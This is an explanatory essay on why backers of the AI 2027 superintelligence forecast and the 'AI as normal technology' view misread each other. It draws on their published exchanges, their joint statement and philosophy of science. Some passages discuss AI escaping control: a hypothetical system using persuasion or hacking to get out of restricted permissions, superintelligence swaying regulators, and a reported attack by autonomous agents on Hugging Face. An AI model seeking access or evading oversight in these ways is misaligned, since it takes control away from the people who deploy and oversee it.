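# Why people committed to one view of AI find it hard to understand a rival view

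## What it means to understand a rival view of AI

Researchers and commentators who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon it will change the world, how much, and whether people will stay in control of it. They also disagree about what their opponents believe. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a general claim about this second disagreement: "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University and are themselves parties to the dispute. A worldview, in roughly their sense, is a set of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, readings of evidence and predictions that support one another. Someone who reads a single sentence from one worldview with the assumptions of another will tend to find it foolish and blame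 the writer.

The claim was convenient for the two of them, since it was their reason for not answering a critic point by point. But they also applied it to themselves, and expected that they would talk past the critic in turn if they wrote such an answer.

Forecasters and advisers have practical reasons to care whether the claim is true. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of very rapid AI progress, and the group behind it now proposes that the world delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, had already warned that drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. An adviser who misunderstands either position will misjudge how much harm would follow from being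 wrong about it. A compromise between the two may contradict itself, because they rest on different accounts of cause and effect. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* for policymakers, aiming to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies. Forecasters face a smaller version of the problem, since two people who give different years for AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do nearly everything a person can) may have different systems in mind. The average of their answers would then not be a forecast for either system.

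### Two worldviews in outline

The superintelligence view is that AI may soon far exceed human ability and transform the world within years. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, present it as a dated scenario, and expect superhuman AI to have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In the scenario, companies use AI systems to help build better ones, which speed up the research further, until AIs can do the research unaided. The field calls this loop recursive self-improvement. A fictional company at first makes a week and a half of normal progress on its algorithms each week, and its next model triples the normal pace. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, adds that slow adoption elsewhere would not delay this, because the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves,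 which are skilled with the tools and face little regulation. People who hold this view also fear losing control of AI, because a company can train a model on written rules but cannot look inside it to check that the training worked.

The dates are less fixed than the title suggests. When the scenario appeared, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year. Three members' medians, the years by which each thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened, were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, and the team has revised them since. The concern is not limited to one group of forecasters. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops such systems, says recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

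The normal-technology view is that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects arrive gradually through adoption. "Normal" likens AI to electricity and the internet; Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion that it does not mean mundane or boring. He and Kapoor argue that before a new capability brings large gains, developers must turn the model into a product, individuals must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must change. Each stage takes time, so they expect the transformation to take decades even if the laboratories move fast. They argue that self-improving AI would not remove most of these limits, because a better model design does not get anyone past a regulator or a slow-moving institution. In the long run they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks but leave people plenty to do, much of it controlling AI systems. On safety, they hold that people can control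 AI without first solving alignment, the problem of training AIs to behave in line with human values and expectations. They recommend resilience, the capacity of institutions to adapt to effects that no one foresaw.

They write that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) still called the framework correct and useful unless or until a discontinuity comes.

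*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out what members of both teams agree on, in wording that each side approved. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that can learn and adapt at least as well as the best humans. Both teams accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. The *AI 2027* team thinks automated research will probably produce strong AGI within that decade, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. Rivals do not always share cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds about the main dispute. Self-improvement is the key point of disagreement for the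 *AI 2027* team, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a crux for them.

Some people who hold other positions reject the choice between these two. Critics who prioritize present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, object that talk of superintelligence distracts from the people AI already hurts. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares language models with markets and bureaucracies and asks how they rearrange relations between people.

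### Four levels of understanding

A person can understand a rival view to different degrees, so studies of "understanding" may measure different things. The four levels below are a working distinction for sorting the evidence and are not taken from the literature.

The least demanding form of understanding is to state the opponent's conclusion in terms the opponent would accept. Even this is harder than it sounds. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, explain that it shows what the *AI 2027* team thinks should happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of caution. A critic who reports that the team has "pushed its forecast back to 2040" has mistaken a recommendation for a prediction.

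Listing reasons an opponent would endorse is harder than stating the opponent's conclusion. For example, someone might know that Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change but wrongly assume this is because they expect AI capabilities to plateau. Their argument allows for capabilities to keep advancing rapidly and attributes the delay to deployment. Steelmanning, which means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can construct, does not guarantee understanding, because critics judge strength by their own assumptions. A believer in rapid progress might credit the other side with the argument that training data will run out, even though the other side does not rely on it.

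Passing as a believer is even harder. An Ideological Turing Test checks whether a person can state an opposing view well enough that judges think they hold it. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal that a machine try to pass for a human in written conversation. Suppose a supporter of the normal-technology view writes a page in the voice of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and builds it around the day a machine suddenly surpasses humanity. Judges who hold the *AI 2027* view would have good reason to be suspicious, because the project insists that its model contains no discontinuities, only smooth growth that becomes very fast.

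The most demanding level of understanding is predicting how an opponent will interpret new evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people on its release in August 2025, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* surged. They called the reaction strange, though an observer might have expected them to claim a victory. In their view, the release was a success because it showed OpenAI turning from raw capability towards usable products, and they added that a breakthrough the next day should not count against them either. Some of the people who misjudged this were new sympathisers, so it seems that people can misread a view while moving towards it.

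In probability theory, a prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true. Evidence shifts people's views when they think it much more probable under one claim than under its rival. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a disappointing model was about as probable whether they were right or wrong about the pace of social change, so they learned very little from it. An opponent would have had to know their likelihoods as well as their conclusion to predict that.

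The levels probably get harder in this order, though there are exceptions. A cynic who assumes that the other camp will dismiss every inconvenient result may predict its reactions fairly well without being able to give any of its reasons. None of the levels requires agreement. Someone could understand a view at all four levels and still reject it as false.

### Three questions to keep apart

Showing that people misread their rivals would not show what causes the misreading or whether it explains the disagreement.

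Misreading opponents means attributing to them a claim, reason or motive that they would not accept as theirs. This standard works fairly well for claims and reasons, because one can show opponents the attribution and ask whether it is right. It works less well for motives, because people sometimes deny motives they do have. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the continuing popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, a wish the writer admits to sharing. The title *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* attributes a motive to every camp. Most people in those camps would presumably deny it, but their denial would be weaker evidence of misreading than if they denied making a claim about dates or mechanisms.

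Narayanan and Kapoor blame the misunderstanding on commitment to a worldview, but it may also have more ordinary causes. They suspect that the word "normal" misled some readers, and say that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* traces much of the quarrel to unstated factual assumptions. Opponents of regulation generally assume that AI will not be that big a deal, advocates of safety measures assume that it soon could be, and each side argues as if the point were settled. An ambiguous title or a missing premise could confuse even a reader with no view of AI. To show that commitment causes the misunderstanding, one would want evidence that committed readers misread a text more often than uncommitted readers of the same text, or that their errors tend to favor their own view.

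If misreading produced a dispute, the dispute should shrink once each side can state the other's position correctly, but it may persist if the two sides differ in their priors or likelihoods. One example is the dispute over benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score AI systems. In their joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI systems may soon outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks. The *AI 2027* team treats some of these tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests measure real work poorly.

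Two forecasters can each explain how the other arrived at a probability and still disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one gives a 60% chance, and the other a 10% chance, to the claim that AI will automate AI research within ten years. An AI system then beats the experts on a research benchmark. The first forecaster thinks this result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise from 3:2 to 9:2, or about 82%. The second thinks the result is equally likely either way and stays at 10%. The gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 72.

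## Recorded exchanges between rival authors

The longest written exchange between the two camps took place in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. That summer Scott Alexander, a physician and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a long reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project published under the whole team's name. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and in November members of both teams signed their statement of common ground.

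Narayanan and Kapoor complained in September that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". Hostility does not explain this, since they called the reply a good-faith effort and Alexander had described them as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". All the texts are public, so anyone can check the complaint against them.

### Can AI far outdo trained forecasters?

In April, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that machines easily beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and that few real-world mental tasks are like chess. Many other tasks, they wrote, have a high "irreducible error" because events are partly random, and human performance is already close to that limit. For example, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools.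 They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Alexander agreed that some error is irreducible but saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. He denied that there is any single human level, since the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million. Tools and methods, he said, raise performance further. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters around 1985 and identified the superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways of weighting and combining many people's forecasts. Alexander argued that someone writing in 1980 would have placed the ceiling at professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at individual superforecasters. He raised evolution only after making this argument, remarking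 that life on the African savanna had not selected people for high scores in forecasting contests. In a footnote he allowed that the limit might be exactly where human forecasters are now, but he did not think Narayanan and Kapoor had given much evidence for it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reproduces the savanna paragraph and describes the whole passage as focused on "human biological limits". Narayanan and Kapoor objected that they reject a biological conception of human ability. In a section of their April essay headed "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology", they argue that modern people are far more powerful than their ancestors because of knowledge and tools, including AI. They asked whether Alexander thought they believed that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. They noticed that he treated human performance as changeable,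 but could not see why he thought this counted against them. They wrote that after several readings they still could not work out where they disagreed with him.

Some elementary statistics helps to locate the disagreement. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so that lower is better. Suppose that candidates with a certain standing in the polls win 70% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, and nobody who has only those polls can do better. A forecaster who says 50% will average 0.25, of which 0.04 was avoidable. Now suppose that better polls split the same candidates into one half who win 90% of the time and another half who win 50% of the time. The best possible average falls to 0.17. In general, if Y is the outcome, X the available information and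 f(X) the forecast,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(P(Y = 1 | X) − f(X))²].

The variance term is the irreducible error for that information, and the remaining term is the error that a better forecaster could remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor explained in September that they had never meant the irreducible error to be a fixed number, and that better data lowers it. On that reading, they are claiming that trained teams with simple tools have already removed nearly all of the avoidable error. Alexander's history is directly relevant because superforecasters and better weighting mostly made better use of information that others already had, so earlier experts would have been wrong to think that no avoidable error remained. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is that forecasting is computationally simple, so a more powerful machine could add little. The disagreement is about how much avoidable error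 is left and has little to do with biology.

Given the heading, a careful reader probably would not have taken the April essay's claims about biology as Alexander did. But he mainly attacked the idea that current human skill is close to a ceiling, and there was some excuse for reading the essay that way. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the limit to the "inherent stochasticity" of events, which sounds permanent, and the passage on forecasting does not mention that better data would lower it. They also changed what they were comparing AI with. A little earlier in the essay, they compare it with people acting with the help of AI, but in the prediction itself they compare it with trained humans, possibly using simple tools.

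Other people who think AI is far from normal read the same passage differently. *AI is Not Normal Technology* acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing AI with humans who use AI, but argues that this makes the claim "approximately true by construction", since every improvement in AI also helps the human side. Its counterexample is protein structure prediction, where it says human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy, the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and speed was not the obstacle. Under Alexander's reply, a reader who supported his overall case told him that Narayanan and Kapoor had left room for small, diminishing improvements. The same reader then said that Narayanan and Kapoor believed AI cannot keep improving without limit, although they had written that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. So people committed to the superintelligence view do not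 all misread the passage in the same way, though their commitment may still make some misreading more likely.

Alexander later returned to the question in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he argued with a different opponent and did not mention Narayanan and Kapoor. He put the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. On a scale where professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfection is 100, he used three rough methods to estimate the ceiling for AI and got 56, 65 and 85. He then imagined a prediction market in which skilled humans gave a 50% chance to an event that would happen. An AI at those ceilings would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. It is unclear whether 54% is "meaningfully" better than 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had admitted in April that their prediction needed more precision and that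 they did not know how much slack to allow. Unless they set a threshold, both sides could conclude from a result of that size that they had been right.

Alexander's response on persuasion is better evidence of misreading than the savanna paragraph. Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their prediction to persuading people against their own self-interest, and had called that condition critical and underappreciated. They pointed out that in one set of tests the people being persuaded risked nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that they might give to charity, as people often do anyway. Alexander quoted the condition but did not discuss it. He asked instead about persuasion in general, wondering whether someone who had only ever seen their native village could have imagined people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as part of the problem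 but discussed only forecasting.

### The request for a scenario

According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, or whenever the world would count as transformed, and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". They think people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures, so they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They also cite the predictions for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team published in 2021. They call the technical predictions eerily accurate but say the ones about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction,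 which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast.

The written record suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor did not address Alexander's main complaint. Alexander complained that the team could not get them "to commit to a specific timeline" in which they gave some probability of transformative AI by some date. They could have given a probability without writing a scenario. They distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from, but in September they defended only their refusal to write scenarios and left the request for a date unanswered. This seems a more ordinary problem than what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called incommensurability, the idea that rival schools may lack a common standard for judging each other, though their reply resembles it.

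Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, to explain why they do not look further ahead. Alexander supplied a possible timeline himself, openly guessing at 50 to 100 years because industrialisation and electrification were about that far apart. He then argued against the thesis "that we shouldn't prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate", which Narayanan and Kapoor had not proposed. They thought it was not useful to picture the more distant world, but they recommended building resilience now, partly to protect against catastrophes. Someone could fairly ask how well a society can prepare for a danger that no one has described, but that objection to their policy does not depend on a timeline.

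They did describe the future to some extent. The second part of their April essay describes a world with advanced AI but gives no dates. In the statement that both teams signed and Asterisk published, they also said they expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This dated forecast is fairly close to what Alexander had wanted.

### Self-improvement as a crux

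Alexander called recursive self-improvement "our key point of disagreement, but something of a sideshow" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. That is accurate, and they accepted that they could have been much more explicit about it. But he left out why they treated it as a sideshow. In the passage he quoted, they began by saying that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They then added some doubts about whether research will speed up at all. They noted that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but that researchers herd around popular ideas and that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields with more papers. Alexander answered these doubts and wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor "only object" that the field might one day become hidebound.

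Elsewhere in the reply, he did address deployment. Besides the AI Futures Project's point that AI companies are their own most important users, he argued that once these companies have superintelligence, they can use it on the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answered only by repeating that a better technical design cannot overcome external bottlenecks. But someone who expects superintelligence would think a technical improvement could do so by producing a system that can persuade regulators. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor did not explain why that would fail. On deployment, neither side addressed the argument the other relied on most.

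It is also doubtful that self-improvement is a crux for only one side. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so it is at least a partial crux for them. They might answer that automated research alone would not change their minds much, and that they would want to see it get past the limits outside the laboratory. In that case, what happens to those limits once AI is doing the research could change minds on both sides, but neither essay includes much about how to tell.

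### Complaints from the other side

Narayanan and Kapoor also misread their opponents. In September they treated Alexander's last point about forecasting as his whole argument, although most of the passage concerned talent, tools and methods. In April, when they wrote that automation of AI research would more likely increase gradually than arrive at "a singular, discontinuous moment", they were arguing against a view the *AI 2027* team does not hold. Alexander compared the growth in his team's model to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The correction had some effect, since the joint statement describes the *AI 2027* view as continuous progress that accelerates rapidly. But Narayanan's 2026 keynote in Seoul still made a discontinuity the condition for giving up his framework.

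Alexander accused Narayanan and Kapoor of attacking a strawman on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. They had warned that nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands, would concentrate the market, and that fostering open-source AI would have the opposite effects. Alexander replied that his team did not want to ban open-source AI while leaving the corporations alone, and that perhaps no safety group did. His complaint is only partly justified, because Narayanan and Kapoor had described a trade-off between policies and had not said that his team favoured such a ban.

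Another complaint depended on what "AI safety research" means. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that current "AI safety research" does not embrace the normal-technology view, and they called for more funding for questions that matter under it. Alexander called the claim false. By his count, papers on matters such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. He also compared Microsoft's figure of over 400 people in its responsible-AI division with a rough estimate of 125 researchers working on technical alignment and existential risk across all companies. His numbers and their sentence could both be right if by "AI safety research" they meant the work of people who use that name for their field. Alexander considered this possibility and dismissed it as a tautology.

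The titles also caused confusion, which can arise without any commitment to a rival worldview. A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* had taken the phrase to mean things like smartphones and autocorrect, and was surprised that Narayanan seemed to expect a gradual path to systems that might run a whole company. At Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, a reviewer admired the label and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

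A later exchange went better. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explained that Narayanan and Kapoor did not think AI boring or unimportant, and listed the bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs that they would consider normal. He accepted their view of the economy but thought the risks might justify extraordinary government action. In their reply of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reported this division correctly and explained why a reader might accept one half of their case without the other. Their argument about jobs depends on organisations adopting AI slowly, but an attacker does not have to wait for them. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Because Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", they openly supplied their own definition, which covers action that is precautionary,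 restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. Even so, Thompson might support a law restricting dangerous releases but not recognise his position in a definition that includes emergency decrees.

### What both teams signed

In July 2025 some members of both teams attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, and tried to find strong disagreements about the near future. According to Asterisk, they found none and were surprised. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted the statement of common ground from what the others had told him, and they rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented their views. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for *AI 2027*. Alexander, whose reply had prompted the complaint about talking past each other,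 is not among the named authors.

The signatories agree on eleven points, including those on benchmarks and strong AGI described earlier. They think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* signatories agree "only barely". None would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They accept that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. On policy, they want more transparency, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise inside governments. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

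Several points are conditional, so the two sides can agree on them while expecting different futures. One such point concerns a world with strong AGI within the next decade. *AI 2027* predicts that world, whereas for Narayanan and Kapoor it is one in which their own view has failed or is no longer useful. Both sides also want controls that work without alignment, but *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

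The statement does not cover the dispute over forecasting and persuasion or whether to restrict open models, and it includes no probability from Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI will arrive by a given year. The signatories hoped to develop measurements that would show early on which of the two futures is coming, but had none to offer yet. The document is limited as evidence that the two sides understood each other, because each side approved the wording of its own position and neither had to state the other's without help.

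Narayanan and Kapoor had already suggested in September that talking works better than writing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they report good success with the 8 to 10 moderated conversations they had taken part in over the previous year. They say that it is much easier to understand the other side when people answer each other immediately, and that people are more willing to ask stupid questions when they know someone will edit the conversation before publication. Their account is plausible and fits the joint statement, but nobody measured how well the participants understood each other before and after. People who agree to a moderated conversation are probably also more patient with opponents than people who would rather write a rebuttal.

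### Reading the same events

Both teams have cited doctors as evidence of how fast AI is spreading. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said that, as a doctor, he found the figure about right. He was disputing what he described as the claim that people will be so concerned about safety that AI may take decades to spread, but the passage he quoted limits that prediction to high-consequence tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The figures come from different questions, though both are described as "use". Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation as evidence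 about adoption accumulates.

The two teams also looked for different things in GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor focused on its automatic switching between models. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. GPT-5 raised that number dramatically. To Narayanan and Kapoor, this showed how long people take to adopt a capability they already have. People who followed *AI 2027* asked whether capabilities were keeping pace with the scenario. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated at the time that GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. In an online discussion of these figures, one of the scenario's authors agreed that progress seemed slower than *AI 2027*, and added that his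 own median forecast had always been later. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team attributed their later dates to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model, without naming GPT-5.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved in both directions. Kokotajlo published an update for the first quarter of 2026 with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed that *AI 2027* had predicted. By November the project had titled another update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A forecast that depends on the pace of AI research ought to change when that pace seems to change, though an opponent might call this inconsistent.

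Narayanan and Kapoor face the opposite suspicion, that no new model could ever count against their view. But they write that evidence of agents reaching the capabilities needed to transform particular fields would "much more acutely stress" their claims about barriers outside the technology. They are turning the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that will report such results. On this account, the evidence to watch is what happens in those fields after a warning.

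In July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The attack does not clearly favour either team, because both had agreed in writing eight months earlier that AI systems would go on being misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Someone on the *AI 2027* side could see the attack as an early sign of what more capable systems will do, while someone on the other side could see it as a failure of ordinary controls and a reason to improve them.

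### An earlier dispute

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a single self-improving AI could quickly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects, as it had in earlier economic growth. After several weeks, Hanson wrote a post comparing their two visions. Yudkowsky replied with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a bare list of his positions. He disliked leaving out his reasons, but thought the two of them had to be clear on what his positions were before they could discuss whether those positions were justified. A few days earlier, he had written that it is very hard to see the sources of a belief inside someone else's head, and that each party has to do that work for itself.

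Six years later Hanson titled another post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, "foom" being their word for such a sudden takeover. "Get" can mean understand or accept. Hanson could describe the idea well enough but lacked a reason to believe one of its main premises. Yudkowsky's list may have clarified his own view, but it did not persuade Hanson.

### The trouble with case records

These exchanges survive because prominent people wrote them and at least one side was dissatisfied. Someone who read *AI 2027*, understood it and quietly disagreed left no rebuttal to examine. These cases therefore cannot show how common misreading is, or whether people misread opponents more often than allies. They also include no uncommitted readers of the same passages for comparison.

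A writer who complains of being misread also decides what the text meant. When Narayanan and Kapoor explained in September that irreducible error depends on the available data, they may have been reporting what they had in mind in April or improving the claim after seeing the objection. They probably could not be entirely sure which. Alexander has the same advantage when he says what his team does and does not recommend. An outsider can compare the wording, as above, but will also find some readings more natural than others. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking both sides to record their views before they meet, as the organisers of an adversarial collaboration between forecasters did.

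## Philosophical accounts of why a worldview is hard to read from outside

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a theory of why they and Alexander talked past each other. They describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, readings of evidence, predictions and possibly values, so a sentence taken out of it loses the premises and definitions that gave it its meaning.

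A chart often cited as proof of rapid AI adoption shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix grew. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it and change how they work. By that definition, two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion to have begun. Their definitions therefore affect which numbers they count as evidence, the evidence supports their prediction of slow change, and the prediction gives them a reason to keep the definitions. The superintelligence view has a similar circle. If AI companies are the users who matter most, slow uptake elsewhere is only weak evidence against rapid transformation.

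Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis looks almost tautological to people who share it, and add that two contradictory worldviews can each look that way to their own supporters.

### Testing beliefs in groups

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the 1900s that scientific beliefs depend on one another in this way, because an experiment never tests a single hypothesis on its own. If a hypothesis and a background assumption together predict an observation, and the prediction fails, this shows only that at least one of them is false. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could have blamed Newton's law of gravitation or their list of planets. They blamed the list, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, some of them looked for another unseen planet, but this time Newton's law was wrong.

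The American philosopher W.V.O. Quine extended the point from physics to everything a person believes. He called our beliefs a fabric that "impinges on experience only along the edges" (quoted in Davidson 1974, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*). A surprise at the edge can lead to a change almost anywhere inside. Quine also denied any sharp line between sentences that are true by definition and sentences that are true because of how the world is. If he was right, someone who revises a theory may also be changing what its words mean, and nobody can say exactly where one change stops and the other starts.

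When a prediction fails, both AI camps can choose which belief to give up. Suppose AI agents beat human experts on every test of AI research, but progress in the laboratories does not speed up. The *AI 2027* team could stop believing that automated research accelerates progress, or decide that the tests measured the wrong skills. Suppose instead that law firms hand most junior work to AI within two years. Narayanan and Kapoor could stop believing that institutions slow adoption, or decide that law had fewer barriers than they thought. Logic alone does not determine which belief either side should give up, because the choice depends on how probable each belief seemed beforehand.

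Duhem and Quine explain how people can go on disagreeing after a test, but not why they misunderstand each other. Someone could know an opponent's whole web of beliefs and predict every adjustment in it. The bundle account can explain misreading only if words also change meaning from one worldview to another.

### Capability, power and control

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn, as a graduate student, found passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed to be nonsense, and he could not believe that someone so able had written them. They made sense once he realised that "motion" in Aristotle covers growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he claimed that supporters of rival paradigms, the frameworks within which scientists work,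 always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he recalled that he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had both concluded that terms such as "force" and "mass" often change meaning from one theory to another. They held that when this happens, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

Something somewhat similar happens with three words in the AI dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. In a passage quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide it into capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do when given a task. Power is how much it can change in the world, which depends on what people give it access to. On this view, control depends largely on how organisations deploy AI, including the permissions they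 grant and the checks they keep.

People who hold the superintelligence view tend to use "capability", "power" and "control" differently. They count planning, persuasion and breaking into computers among a system's capabilities. They expect enough capability to bring power, because a system seeking more access could get it by persuading people or hacking. They use "control" to mean staying in charge of a system that may be trying to escape, which a list of permissions does not guarantee.

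The sentence "An AI can become far more capable without gaining power, so people can keep control of it without solving alignment" is true in the normal-technology vocabulary but false in the superintelligence vocabulary. In the first, a model that gets better at every task still has only the access people have given it, and they can limit that access whatever the model's aims are. In the second, the ability to gain access is one of the capabilities that has grown, so people stay in control only if the system's aims do not lead it to use that ability, and making sure of that is the alignment problem. Readers on each side will find their own answer obvious and may wonder how an intelligent person could miss it.

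Rewriting the sentence without the disputed words shows how much of the disagreement is about words. Suppose a company has a system that is better than any expert at persuasion and hacking. The company runs it on computers with restricted permissions, and the system tries to get out. Will it succeed within a year? The *AI 2027* team would probably say yes. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say no, or first dispute that a system could be so much better than people at persuasion. The two sides would still disagree about the facts, but the rewording lets them see that.

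A worldview also includes judgments about what should happen. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits to AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. A reader who takes this only as a forecast will look for evidence that the limits will hold, and may not notice that Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend keeping them in place.

### Too little common ground to argue

A clear vocabulary would not be enough if the two sides disagreed about what counts as a good argument. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, says that ordinary argument needs a background of shared beliefs and preferences. He imagines someone explaining that he chose his route through town so he could pick up the fish last. A companion objects that the ice cream would melt, which is a good reason only because they both want their ice cream frozen. Argument also needs an agreed way of settling questions.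 Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, but it is pointless to argue with a fan who rejects record books altogether.

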